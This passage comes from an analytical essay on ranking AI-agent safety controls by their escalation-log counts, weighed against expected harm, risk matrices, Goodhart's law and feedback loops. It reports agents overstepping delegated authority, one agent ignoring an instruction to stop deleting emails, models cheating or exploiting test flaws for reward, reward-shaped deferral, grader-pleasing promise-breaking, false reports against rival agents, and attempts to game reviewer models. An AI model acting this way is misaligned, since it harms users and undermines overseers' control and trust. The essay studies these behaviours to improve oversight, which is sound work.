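An agent may not recognise the risk, as with the hidden faults in Gomez's experiment. One of the 14 kinds of pressure Zhang and colleagues describe is a system that has changed since its documentation was written. An agent that follows the documentation might overwrite the wrong records without any sign that it should ask. Every agent that reads the same page could make the same mistake, so this kind of harm could be missing from the log indefinitely.

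In other cases the agent notices that an action matters but thinks it has permission. In one of Anthropic's four incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because the company had the same name as the fictional target and was reachable from the exercise network. When Anthropic replayed the run with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. So the model could take authorisation into account, but it had almost never questioned its assumption.

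Ordinary instructions can cause this problem too. A request may be vague about where to stop, an old permission may seem to still apply, or a user's settings may contradict their latest request. Zhang and colleagues compared 87 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the pressure on the agent was an attack or innocent. Agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under innocent pressure and 17.6% under attack, so a developer who looked mainly for attacks would miss many of these cases.

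An agent can also lose a limit that the user stated clearly. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts how Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for approval. The agent started deleting, apparently because the instruction had dropped out of its working memory as it processed a large inbox, which left it with no rule to ask about. She told it to stop from her phone, but it kept going, and she had to run to her computer. In another study that Bouke cites, agents overstepped in 87% of runs when a summary of the conversation left out the limits on their authority.

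Reviewers may share the agent's mistake if they see only the proposed action. *Same Action, Different Justification* describes a test with pairs of runs that end in the same action, one authorised and one not. AI reviewers saw the tool, its target and its settings, but not the steps that led to the action. They could tell the runs apart when the user's intention was visible, but almost never when the answer depended on what authority someone had delegated or on whether the earlier steps could be verified. In the verification cases, they mostly approved the unauthorised action, which the log would show as an ordinary approval.

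The lack of a working channel explains the Opus 4.6 case and probably part of the Hugging Face one. In ImpossibleBench, the set of impossible programming tasks, giving GPT-5 a way to flag a task for a person cut its cheating from 54% of runs to 9%. Bouke points out that these figures don't show whether the model stopped more often or was less inclined to cheat in the first place. Even when a channel exists, using it may take more effort than a shortcut, which Zhang and colleagues list as another pressure.

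Some harm builds up over many steps that are each acceptable. Suppose an agent gives a delivery company one customer's address each time it arranges a shipment. The company needs every address, but after a year it holds most of the customer list. No single step calls for a refusal or a block, and the agent may not remember the earlier ones. There is little evidence on this because tests are usually short. Zhang and colleagues limited their runs to five minutes and 35 turns, and they note that failures which develop over days might not appear.

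Long runs can also weaken the effect of an instruction that is still in the agent's context. Anthropic inserted a reminder about the limits of the task at several points in the transcript of the original Mythos 5 run, which had more than 1,800 actions. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

An agent may also conceal what it has done, which makes both attempted and successful oversteps look rarer than they are.

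Finally, an agent may act where no control checks its actions. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, a user asked for this quarter's target figure. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched outside its assigned folder and read a private finance file, and the test environment had no control to stop it. Of the 22 incidents in Bouke's audit, 19 involved internet access from an environment that was supposed to be isolated.

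Whether a harmful action produces a log entry can depend entirely on the controls in place. Anthropic ran its security exercises without the safeguards it applies to released models, as is usual for such tests. It later found that the safeguards for Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it examined in depth, and that Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. The log would have recorded those blocks, but without the controls, the only possible entries were the agent's own refusals and reports. A developer who builds controls where entries are most frequent will therefore tend to add them where some controls already exist.

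## Frequency and expected harm

Even a complete log could lead a developer to build the wrong control, because counting entries gives the same weight to a mistake that wastes five minutes as to one that destroys a customer database. Ranking controls by the number of entries works only if the types of situation with the most entries are also the ones where a control would prevent the most harm.

### What a control is worth

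Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, compare AI companies' safety arguments with those of older industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They use the standard engineering definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. A developer can reduce a risk by making the harm less likely, less severe or both, and whatever remains is the residual risk. The value of a control is then

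(expected harm without the control − expected harm with it) ÷ cost of the control.

Both estimates of harm should account for existing protection. If a sandbox stops 99 of every 100 dangerous deletions, a second control can prevent only the remaining one, no matter how many blocks the sandbox has logged.

The table shows another invented month. The expected harm is what the company would lose on average if nobody stopped any of the actions.

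| Situation type | Log entries | How often harm follows | Cost when it does | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package installs | 4,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| Writes to shared storage | 150 | 1 in 50 | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Deletion in a live database | 1 | 1 in 2 | $1 million | $500,000 |
| Data leak | 0 | 0.2 leaks a month | $2 million | $400,000 |

Package installs rank first by frequency, although they do the least harm of the four types. The deletion ranks last among the logged types but accounts for more than half of the total expected harm. The leak isn't in the ranking, perhaps because the agent treats sharing the data as permitted.

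Installs are 4,000 times as frequent as deletions, but the average deletion costs a million times as much as the average install ($500,000 against 50 cents). The more frequent type should rank higher only if the ratio of the frequencies is larger than the ratio of the harms per occurrence. Among agents' actions, the ratio of the harms can easily be larger. Anthropic describes a long session in which Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand parts of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The reviewer model stopped it, so the whole episode might appear in a log as only a few entries.

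The cost of each control can change the order again. If a control that prevented every bad deletion cost $100,000 a month, it would prevent $5 of harm per dollar spent. A control for shared storage that cost $5,000 a month would prevent $12 of harm per dollar, so a company with a small budget should start with that one. A control for package installs would have to cost less than about $170 a month to match the shared storage control.

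These estimates don't need to be precise. The developer could have overestimated the harm from deletions eightfold, and deletions would still rank above storage. Expected harm is less helpful for extreme outcomes. Feakins and colleagues point out that if a system had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity of that risk would seem infinite, and no other risk would get money. British safety regulation deals with this by requiring companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets them stop when the cost of reducing a risk further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

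### The best argument for frequency

Frequent approval prompts can do harm even when the requested actions are harmless, because the prompts cause approval fatigue. Testers in an Anthropic experiment caught about 17% of dangerous commands at first but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The person who sees the deletion prompt may have already answered dozens of prompts about package installs. With a 5% chance of catching the deletion, this person would prevent $25,000 of expected harm, compared with $85,000 at 17%. If removing the install prompts restored the higher rate, it would prevent another $60,000 of expected harm from the deletion, which is 30 times the expected harm from the installs themselves. It would also save the time spent on 4,000 prompts, which costs $8,000 a month at the earlier figure of $2 per interruption.

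The company could allow the installs without building a new control. A reviewer who catches 5% of harmful installs prevents only $100 of harm a month, so the company would lose very little by dropping the review.

The $60,000 figure depends on some strong assumptions, including that the install prompts cause the low catch rate. In the experiment, testers who had answered more prompts had also been working longer, and they may just have been tired. Anthropic doesn't report what happened when somebody removed the harmless prompts and left the rest of the session unchanged.

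The same person also has to see both kinds of prompt. If 100 programmers share the 4,000 installs evenly over 20 working days, each answers two a day, far fewer than 50 in a session. The testers' rates also have to apply to real work. A programmer who recognises the name of the company's main database might do much better than 17%, whether or not they also see the other prompts.

The argument is even weaker for companies that use a reviewer model. Anthropic's model does not get tired, and it blocked 89% of the same commands. If it blocked the database deletion at the same rate, using it for that one decision instead of a tired reviewer would save $420,000, seven times as much as removing the install prompts.

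Even where fatigue is the main problem, the developer has to know what the rare actions could cost. If the deletion would cost $10,000 instead of $1 million, a more alert reviewer would save only $600 on it. The number of entries is a good guide to which prompts take up people's time, but the safety benefit of removing those prompts depends on the rare actions, which add few entries to the log.

### Adding a severity score

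An obvious fix is to have someone rate the severity of each situation type and combine that rating with the count. Many organisations do this with a risk matrix, a table that assigns a priority to each combination of frequency and severity. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) notes that these tables are popular in fields from terrorism analysis to highway construction, but that little research has checked whether they improve decisions.

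A small matrix for the invented month shows what can go wrong. Suppose a type scores 1 for frequency if it has fewer than 10 entries, 2 if it has 10 to 1,000, and 3 if it has more. It scores 1 for severity if the harm costs less than $10,000, 2 if it costs $10,000 to $500,000, and 3 if it costs more. Its priority is the product of the two scores.

| Situation type | Frequency | Severity | Priority | Expected harm |
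|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes to shared storage | 2 | 2 | 4 | $60,000 |
| Package installs | 3 | 1 | 3 | $2,000 |
| Deletion in a live database | 1 | 3 | 3 | $500,000 |

Storage ranks first, and the deletion ties with the installs even though its expected harm is 250 times as high. This happens because each band covers a wide range. A drop from 4,000 entries to 1 lowers a type's score by only two points, the same as a drop in severity from $1 million to $5,000.

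The matrix uses the number of log entries when it should use the number of harmful events, but correcting this isn't enough. One problem might cause 0.9 harmful events a month at $400,000 each, and another 1.1 a month at $12,000 each. If the boundary between low and medium frequency is one event a month, the second problem gets the higher priority, although the first does 27 times as much harm. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) retells an example from Cox in which a matrix from a US military standard reverses the order of two environmental hazards in a similar way.

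Cox found that matrices do worst when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, and that they can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. The invented month and many real collections of risks have this pattern.

Careful design of the matrix helps only up to a point. The Eight to Late blog post *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the rules a matrix must follow for its priorities to agree with a numerical ranking. Under these rules, no cell in the lowest frequency band can have top priority, because that band includes events so rare that their expected harm is close to zero, however harmful each one would be. A developer who followed the rules could therefore never give the database deletion top priority while it stayed in that band.

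Talbot (2018) defends risk matrices as a way to keep a workshop on track and get timely results, but accepts that inexperienced or biased people can produce misleading ratings with them. Matrices may well be useful for starting a discussion. But someone who can say that a deletion would cost "more than $500,000" can usually also give a rough estimate, and multiplying rough estimates preserves large differences that are lost when values are grouped into bands.

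### Risk priority numbers

Hospitals have borrowed a more elaborate scoring method, failure mode and effects analysis, from the aerospace and car industries. A team lists the ways a process could fail and scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and detectability (how likely people are to notice it). The team then multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number. Scoring detectability is an improvement on an escalation log because it makes the team think about failures that nobody would report.

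Multiplying the scores is the weak point because, as Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) explain in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, the scores only rank failures. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. If 4 means a loss of $10,000 and 8 means $10 million, treating 8 as double greatly understates the worse failure.

Shebl and colleagues list four objections by an earlier critic, Bowles. First, the priority numbers run from 1 to 1,000, but only 120 values are possible, so gaps between them are hard to interpret. The two highest, for example, are 1,000 and 900. Second, very different failures can get the same number. For example, 24 combinations of scores give 120. Third, small changes in a score can have very different effects. If two failures both start at 192, raising severity from 3 to 4 adds 64 points when the other scores are both 8,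 while raising it from 8 to 9 adds 24 points when the other scores are 3 and 8. Fourth, nobody can say whether one point of severity is worth one point of probability without considering costs, and a team that knows the costs can calculate expected harm directly.

Shebl and colleagues also compared the method with an incident log. Two hospital teams had analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. The hospitals' incident database contained 22 relevant reports from three years. Seven were about missed doses, the most common kind of failure in the database, which neither team had thought of. This is a good reason to keep reading logs, even if their counts are a poor way to rank problems.

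The teams also expected much worse consequences than people reported. Most of their severity scores were between 5 and 7 out of 10, while every comparable report in the database recorded no harm or minor harm. Shebl and colleagues suggest that the teams sometimes assumed the worst, whereas the people who filed reports had seen what happened. There were only 13 comparable reports, so the gap may be smaller in general. Like the hospital teams, anyone who scores blocked actions in an agent's log has to estimate harm without seeing it, because those actions never ran.

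### BP's Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, an explosion and fire at BP's oil refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP had been tracking safety figures closely, but they mostly covered a different kind of accident.

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), often called the Baker Panel, distinguishes personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, fires and explosions, which are rarer but can kill many people at once. BP's injury rates had improved considerably, and the company wrongly took this as a sign that its process safety was acceptable too.

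The US Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes how injury rates affected decisions about BP's Texas City refinery. In July 2004 the refinery told a visiting executive that its injury rate was the "best ever". A month later its process safety manager told plant managers that serious process incidents were easy to ignore because they were infrequent. By then, process safety losses at Texas City had reached $136 million that year, over 90% of the total for BP's refineries. Senior executives considered intervening further but decided against it because injury rates had improved.

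BP could have learned more from how often oil, gas or other material leaked from its equipment. These leaks rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, and BP tracked the figure but didn't manage it. Leaks are also fairly frequent, but they have much more in common with an explosion than minor injuries do. So the failure at Texas City is an argument against using minor injuries to judge the risk of an explosion, not against counting frequent events.

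Even the relevant warnings were poorly recorded. The disaster involved a system for venting surplus liquid and vapour that had already had eight incidents. Three were missing from BP's databases, and staff had filed the other five as environmental releases. BP investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents, so a ranking of safety incidents by category would have left out most of them. In the tower that overflowed, the liquid had also risen above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of startups over five years, and operators hadn't reported it.

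BP was judging how safe the refinery was, whereas the proposal is about choosing the next control, but both uses assume that frequent problems share causes with the most harmful ones. Better handrails prevent falls but don't stop a tower from overflowing. Similarly, a control for package installs won't protect a live database unless the two problems share a cause, such as an agent with too many permissions.

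### Do minor accidents predict major ones?

Many safety managers believe that minor and major accidents share causes. The idea comes from Herbert Heinrich, who argued in the 1930s that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury, a ratio usually drawn as a triangle with the major injury at the top. If minor accidents have the same causes as major ones, a company can prevent disasters by working on its most frequent small problems. It would then be much more plausible to rank safety controls by how often the problems they address appear in agents' logs.

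Critics doubt both the numbers and the causes. According to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, the safety consultant Fred Manuele pointed out that Heinrich changed the ratio in later editions without explanation and that his original files no longer exist. Manuele also argued that deaths and severe injuries often happen without warning from lesser incidents.

Modern data support part of Heinrich's idea. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) used records from more than 25,000 US mining sites from 2000 to 2012. Sites with more minor incidents in one year were more likely to have a death in the next. More severe incidents predicted deaths better, though this depended on how the researchers defined severity. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020) also found that lesser incidents at a mine can predict deaths a year later, with significant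 caveats. In Chile, *Heinrich's pyramid and occupational safety* (2018) followed more than 50,000 companies for 28 months. It statistically rejected the fixed ratio but found the error small enough for the triangle to be useful in practice.

By contrast, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR*, found no discernible association in data from construction companies between deaths and the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), the number of injuries needing more than first aid per 200,000 hours of work. They concluded that recordable injuries occur almost entirely at random.

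The two sets of results may differ partly because they measure different things. In TRIR, a cut that needs four stitches counts the same as a death, and a near miss that could have killed somebody doesn't count at all. But US mines have to report roof falls, explosions and hoist failures even when nobody is hurt. Such incidents are minor only because people were lucky, so it isn't surprising if they predict deaths. An agent's log contains serious near misses like these, such as a blocked deletion of a live database, along with trivial events, such as a prompt about a documentation page.

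Even the favourable studies show only that a *site* with many minor incidents is more likely to have a death, perhaps because it is badly run. They don't show whether the most common *type* of incident at that site is the one that leads to deaths, which is what a developer needs to know. A mine with many sprained ankles and loose roofs may be dangerous, but better boots won't prevent a roof collapse. Similarly, a sudden rise in blocks might justify a closer look at a company's agents, but the largest group of blocks could still be the wrong one to address first.

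### Estimating rare events

Rare types are hard to rank by expected harm because there is little data on them. Hallowell and colleagues give the example of a company with one injury in 200,000 hours. The 95% confidence interval, a range of rates reasonably compatible with that result, runs from 0.18 to 5.66 injuries per 200,000 hours. If the company has two injuries in the next 200,000 hours, the number has doubled, but chance could easily produce that difference.

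The same calculation for the single database deletion in the invented month suggests that the company's agents might attempt between 0.18 and 5.66 deletions in an average month. At $500,000 of expected harm per deletion, that is between $90,000 and $2.8 million a month. Even the low end is above the $60,000 for shared storage. A developer who knows the cost per event can therefore sometimes choose correctly without knowing the rate accurately.

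Other types may not have appeared yet. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next entry will belong to a new type:

number of types with exactly one entry ÷ total number of entries.

This works because someone who had seen every other entry in the log would find an entry's type new only if no other entry had that type. The share of entries that are the only one of their type therefore shows how often an entry's type would have been new to such a person.

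The invented log has 4,151 entries, and database deletion is the only type that appears once, so the chance that the next entry is of a new type is about 1 in 4,151, or 0.02%. If ten types appeared once, the chance would be about 0.24%, and the developer should expect roughly ten entries of new types among the next 4,151. An estimate based on a single type is very rough. It also depends on how entries are grouped, since sorting installs by package name could create hundreds of types with one entry each.

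The 0.02% chance is a share of log entries, so it can be small even when the expected harm is large. The database deletion also makes up 0.02% of the log, but its expected harm is 250 times that of the 4,000 installs.

If a type of harm hasn't happened in *n* independent opportunities, the rule of three says its true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. At a harm rate of *p*, the chance of no harm in *n* opportunities is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*. A higher rate would make the absence of harm rather surprising.

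Even if all 150 writes to shared storage went well, the rate of harm could be 3 in 150, or 1 in 50. That is the rate in the table, and it would mean $60,000 of expected harm a month. The rule gives even less assurance about rarer actions. To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 database deletions do harm, the company would need about 3,000 deletions without an accident, which would take 250 years at one a month. The Baker Panel made a similar point when it warned that time without a process accident doesn't necessarily mean that all is well.

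The rule of three also requires somebody to know that no harm occurred, and an escalation log can't establish that for silent harms. If a company had no data leaks for a year, the rate could still be as high as 0.25 a month, slightly above the 0.2 in the table. But if people notice only one leak in ten, a company with no *noticed* leaks for a year could still have as many as 2.5 leaks a month, or $5 million of expected harm. If nobody would ever notice a leak, a year without noticed leaks puts no upper limit on the rate.

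The Good-Turing estimate doesn't help with such leaks either, because it only predicts the type of the next log entry. Leaks that never produce an entry don't affect it, so the estimate for the invented log would be 0.02% whether the company lost data this way once a decade or every day.

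## What happens when the ranking becomes a target

After building the control for the top-ranked situation type, a developer who follows the proposal collects another month of entries and ranks the types again. The stability premise is that the premises about coverage, meaning and ranking stay true throughout. Economists and social scientists gave reasons to doubt this kind of assumption in the 1970s, and the way companies train agents adds newer ones.

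### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the growth of the money supply. The statistical relationships behind the targets then broke down, most severely for the figures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once policymakers put pressure on it to control something. He meant the remark as an aside, but it became known as Goodhart's law, and Goodhart (2006) later used it to examine the European Central Bank's strategy.

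The social scientist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about public programmes at around the same time. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976) is the source of Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is supposed to monitor.

Goodhart's law predicts that the counts in an escalation log will stop tracking harm once a developer acts on them. Under Campbell's law, the escalations themselves may also get worse, because people and agents have a reason to ask or report just to influence the count.

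### Four ways the count can come apart from the harm

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. In each, someone pursues a goal by acting on an imperfect measure of it. Here the goal is to prevent harm, and the measure is the number of log entries.

In the *regressional* variant of Goodhart's law, picking the highest score also selects for luck. Suppose 20 situation types each average 100 entries a month and differ only by chance. The top type will typically have about 119 entries, then probably fall back to near 100 the next month. A control for that type would seem to have cut entries by 16% even if it did nothing. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this variant as apparently the easiest to beat, because someone who knows how noisy a measure is can discount its highest values.

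The damage from the noise depends on how the errors are distributed. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), normally distributed errors have only a weak effect, but if huge errors are common enough, the highest scores can correspond to worse results. An escalation log could have errors like that, since one agent stuck in a loop overnight might add thousands of entries unless the software stops it.

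*Extremal.* A relationship that holds in the usual range can fail outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limit. Suppose that among teams with 20 to 200 prompts a week, those with more prompts do riskier work. The riskiest team, whose work would trigger 2,000 prompts, may have hardly any in its log and look like the safest, because frustrated users switch to what OpenAI calls Full Access mode. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the sandbox then no longer blocks harmful actions.

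In a causal failure, the developer's own action breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Suppose a developer adds four required fields to the form that agents use to report faults, and reports fall from 60 a month to 25 because fewer agents complete the form, even though all the faults are still there.

In the adversarial case, somebody with different goals manipulates the measure. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras and killed them for the money. Suppose a company funds a control once a type of situation reaches 300 log entries a month. A team that wants the control could tell its agents to repeat a blocked request until there are 300 entries of that type.

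Only the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law requires someone to have a stake in the number of logged refusals and escalations. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes its language model experiments as unlikely to capture this variant because the models weren't powerful enough to manipulate their scores, but today's models are.

### Agents that learn what earns a reward

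Cursor, which makes coding software, trains its Composer model partly by reinforcement learning on real users' responses. It turns those responses into a reward and adjusts the model to increase that reward. Cursor can release a new version every five hours.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor's Composer model learned to put off risky edits by asking for clarification. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so a bad edit could lower its reward but a question could not. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward. Without that change, editing would have fallen steeply.

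A developer who counted those questions would have seen risky edits climb the ranking, even though users' requests hadn't changed. Another flaw had the opposite effect. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, and the model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Such a call probably wouldn't appear in an escalation log, since nobody has refused, escalated or blocked anything.

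In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether training teaches models to please a grader, the automated process that scores their work. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other these preferences were swapped. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

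| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the late version's behaviour depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. On 14 coding tests, the models also sided with the grader more often as training went on, though the trend was stronger on some tests than others. Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested. These versions also lacked the safety training that a released model has had.

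None of the tests measured how often a model asks for permission. But if an agent has learned to follow its grader, how often it escalates will partly reflect what it thinks the grader rewards. A developer could accidentally change that belief, and the ranking with it.

Agents also have a reason to get around a reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues point out that developers train the main agent to complete tasks, so it may come to treat an approval requirement as an obstacle. OpenAI monitors for attempts to game its reviewer model and automatically stops a session after repeated denials.

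### Rewarding agents for stopping

After agents in a security test broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI decided to reward some kinds of escalation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes graders that score how an agent handled a task as well as whether it finished. They reward an agent for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification, or stopping safely when necessary. OpenAI is extending these graders to more of its training.

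If training sometimes rewards cheating and never rewards stopping, it will favour cheating. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the incident, and that training then reinforced it. One agent that was supposed to recreate a software package found an unknown flaw in the testing interface, used it to copy the original, and received a high reward.

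Agents may report sound tasks as broken because the tasks are hard. Suppose a finished task earns a reward of 1, an accepted report earns *R*, and cheating on a broken task goes unnoticed 30% of the time. An agent that only maximizes reward will report the fault if *R* is above 0.3. If the agent has a 10% chance of finishing a hard but sound task, and the grader accepts 20% of false reports, then trying earns 0.1 on average and a false report earns 0.2 × *R*. The agent will therefore try only if *R* is below 0.5.

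A reward between 0.3 and 0.5 would therefore discourage both cheating and false reports. But if the grader accepts 40% of false reports, *R* has to be below 0.25 to keep the agent trying, which is too low to discourage cheating. The proposal depends on how well the grader can tell a broken task from a hard one. Developers can deliberately break some training tasks, so they know the right answer for those. Grading is harder when nobody knows whether a task has a solution, and OpenAI says some tasks in the test that led to the incident may have none. Requests for clarification, such as Composer's surplus questions, may be even harder to grade.

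Even at a low rate, false reports could outnumber correct ones in a log. If 20 of 1,000 tasks are broken, and an agent reports 18 of those along with 5% of the 980 sound ones, 49 of its 67 reports are wrong. Nearly all the reports in Gomez's experiment were right, but every task there had a fault, and the agents weren't rewarded for reporting. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give a false-report rate for agents trained with the new graders.

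### Teams and competitors

People can change the counts without retraining the agents. If a manager judges a team on having few escalations, the team can write broad allow rules. The prompts will stop the same day and the log will get shorter, but the agents will be more dangerous. If a company judges its safety staff on how many problems they find, they can add rules that trigger more prompts, and the log will get longer even though the agents may be no safer.

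Agents may also file false reports to hurt each other. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) found this in three simulations, in which agents marketed products on social media, competed as chatbot services, or fished in a shared lake. Agents could report rivals for breaking the rules, and any reported agent was removed. Half the agents came from a model that Ye and Steinhardt had trained on bad advice and insecure code, unrelated to the simulations or to reporting.

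In the marketing and chatbot simulations, these misaligned agents filed a much higher share of false reports than the others. Some wrote in their reasoning that a report could eliminate a competitor. Well-behaved agents disappeared nearly as fast as misaligned ones. In the fishing simulation, the misaligned agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt think this is because overfishing harms everyone else on the lake, so even a selfish agent gains from reporting the agent responsible.

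Having a small AI model check each report before acting on it improved the results in all 12 combinations of simulation and type of bad agent. Removing agents whose reports failed the check worked very well against heavy abuse, but it also punished honest mistakes, and in one combination it did worse than chance. The most dependable method gave each reporter a reputation:

reputation = (2 + *v*) ÷ (3 + *v* + *k* × (1 + 2 + … + *f*)),

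where *v* is the number of reports that passed the check, *f* is the number that failed, and *k* sets how heavily failures count. A new reporter starts at 67%. With *k* = 3, four valid reports and one false one give 60%, while four of each give 16%. Reports from agents with a low reputation carry less weight, so the penalty for each further false report grows but an occasional error costs little. This method came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations.

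A developer could weight log entries in the same way, provided somebody checks enough of them. Weighting is less necessary for a coding agent that works alone for one programmer, because it has no rival to remove. Gomez attributes the honest reports in that experiment partly to such conditions. The danger of false reports is greater on a platform where agents from different companies compete for the same work. Gomez also warns that an agent could fabricate the evidence in a report, so the developer should verify its contents and sender.

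### How a ranking can reinforce itself

The ranking can drift even if nobody tries to influence it, because controls change what gets logged. When OpenAI's reviewer model took over approvals, for example, questions to users became rare, although the agents were doing the same work.

Police forces have had a related problem with software that uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, applied a published algorithm from the company PredPol to drug crimes in Oakland, California. Two areas had about 200 times as many recorded drug arrests as other areas, although health surveys suggested drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. The algorithm kept choosing places the records already over-represented.

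Lum and Isaac then assumed that officers under pressure to be productive would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. With those extra crimes in the data, the algorithm predicted with increasing confidence that most crime was in the places where it had already sent them. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* adds that this would happen even if the initial records had been representative.

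*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop with an urn of red and black balls. Red balls stand for recorded crimes in area A and black balls for those in area B. Each day somebody draws a ball, puts it back, and sends the only officer to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime, the urn gets another ball of that colour.

Suppose the urn starts with one ball of each colour and the officer finds a crime on every visit. The table shows what happens when the first three draws are all red.

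| Round | Chance of drawing red | Balls afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 red, 1 black |
| 2 | 2/3 | 3 red, 1 black |
| 3 | 3/4 | 4 red, 1 black |

The chance of three reds is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or 25%, and the chance of three blacks is the same. So the officer has a 50% chance of spending all three days in one area, compared with 25% if a coin toss decided each visit. Although the two areas have the same amount of crime, every split of the patrols is equally likely in the long run, and there is a 20% chance that one area gets more than 90% of them.

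If the crime rates differ at all, the urn model eventually sends every patrol to the area with more crime. In Ensign and colleagues' example, the chance of finding a crime is 10% in one area and 11% in the other. They think patrols should be proportional to crime, which would put about 52% in the second area, but the model eventually puts 100% there.

With rates that close, an urn that starts with 100 balls of each colour and keeps every ball would typically need trillions of entries before the second area had 90% of them. The loop runs much faster if old entries drop out, as they do when a developer uses only the latest month's entries for the ranking.

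Suppose a safety team inspects 1,000 agent sessions a month, some involving email and others databases. It finds an overstep in 11% of the email sessions and 10% of the database sessions. It starts by inspecting 500 of each, then divides each month's inspections in proportion to the previous month's log entries for each type.

| Month | Email sessions inspected | Email entries | Database entries |
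|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 55 | 50 |
| 2 | 524 | 58 | 48 |
| 3 | 548 | 60 | 45 |
| 13 | 758 | 83 | 24 |
| 25 | 908 | 100 | 9 |

After two years the log contains about eleven times as many oversteps with email as with databases, although the underlying rates have stayed at 11% and 10%.

Ensign and colleagues ran a version of the urn that drops old crimes, using data for two areas of Oakland. They started with 609 balls for the first area and 379 for the second, matching the number of past incidents in each. Estimated drug use would have justified sending 56.7% of patrols to the first area, but the model ended up sending all of them there.

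To correct the loop, they propose discarding more of the entries from places that get more attention. If officers spend 90% of their time in one area, the police should discard 90% of the crimes they discover there and only 10% of those from elsewhere. In month 25 of the example, the team would keep about 9% of the email entries and 91% of the database entries. On average, that leaves about 9.2 email entries and 8.4 database entries, which is the correct ratio of 11 to 10. Dividing each count by the number of inspections also corrects the ratio, without discarding anything. In the Oakland simulations, the corrected urn settled close to the right split.

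Crimes that residents report also weaken the loop, because they reach the police regardless of where the patrols are. If these reports reflect the true rates and count as much as discovered crimes, Ensign and colleagues' formula puts 54% of patrols in the area with the 11% rate, close to the correct 52%. User complaints could have a similar effect on an agent's log. But residents of some neighbourhoods report crime more readily than others, and users of some agents probably complain more readily than users of others.

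### Where the policing comparison breaks down

The correction works only if the team knows how often it inspected sessions. It can count those inspections, but it doesn't know how likely an agent was to speak up on its own. Weighting also can't account for a type of situation that nobody inspects.

Patrols in the urn model only discover crime, but many safety controls prevent the action. A control can therefore raise the number of log entries by detecting more actions, or lower it by preventing them.

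| Change | Entries of that type | Harm of that type |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor watches actions that nobody checked before | Rise | Stays the same until someone acts on the findings |
| A block rule stops actions that used to run unchecked | Rise | Falls |
| A block rule replaces a permission prompt | Stay about the same, or rise if agents retry | Falls if people were approving dangerous actions |
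| The company takes a tool away from the agent | Fall | Falls, unless the agent finds another way |
| A standing rule allows the action | Fall | Stays the same or rises |

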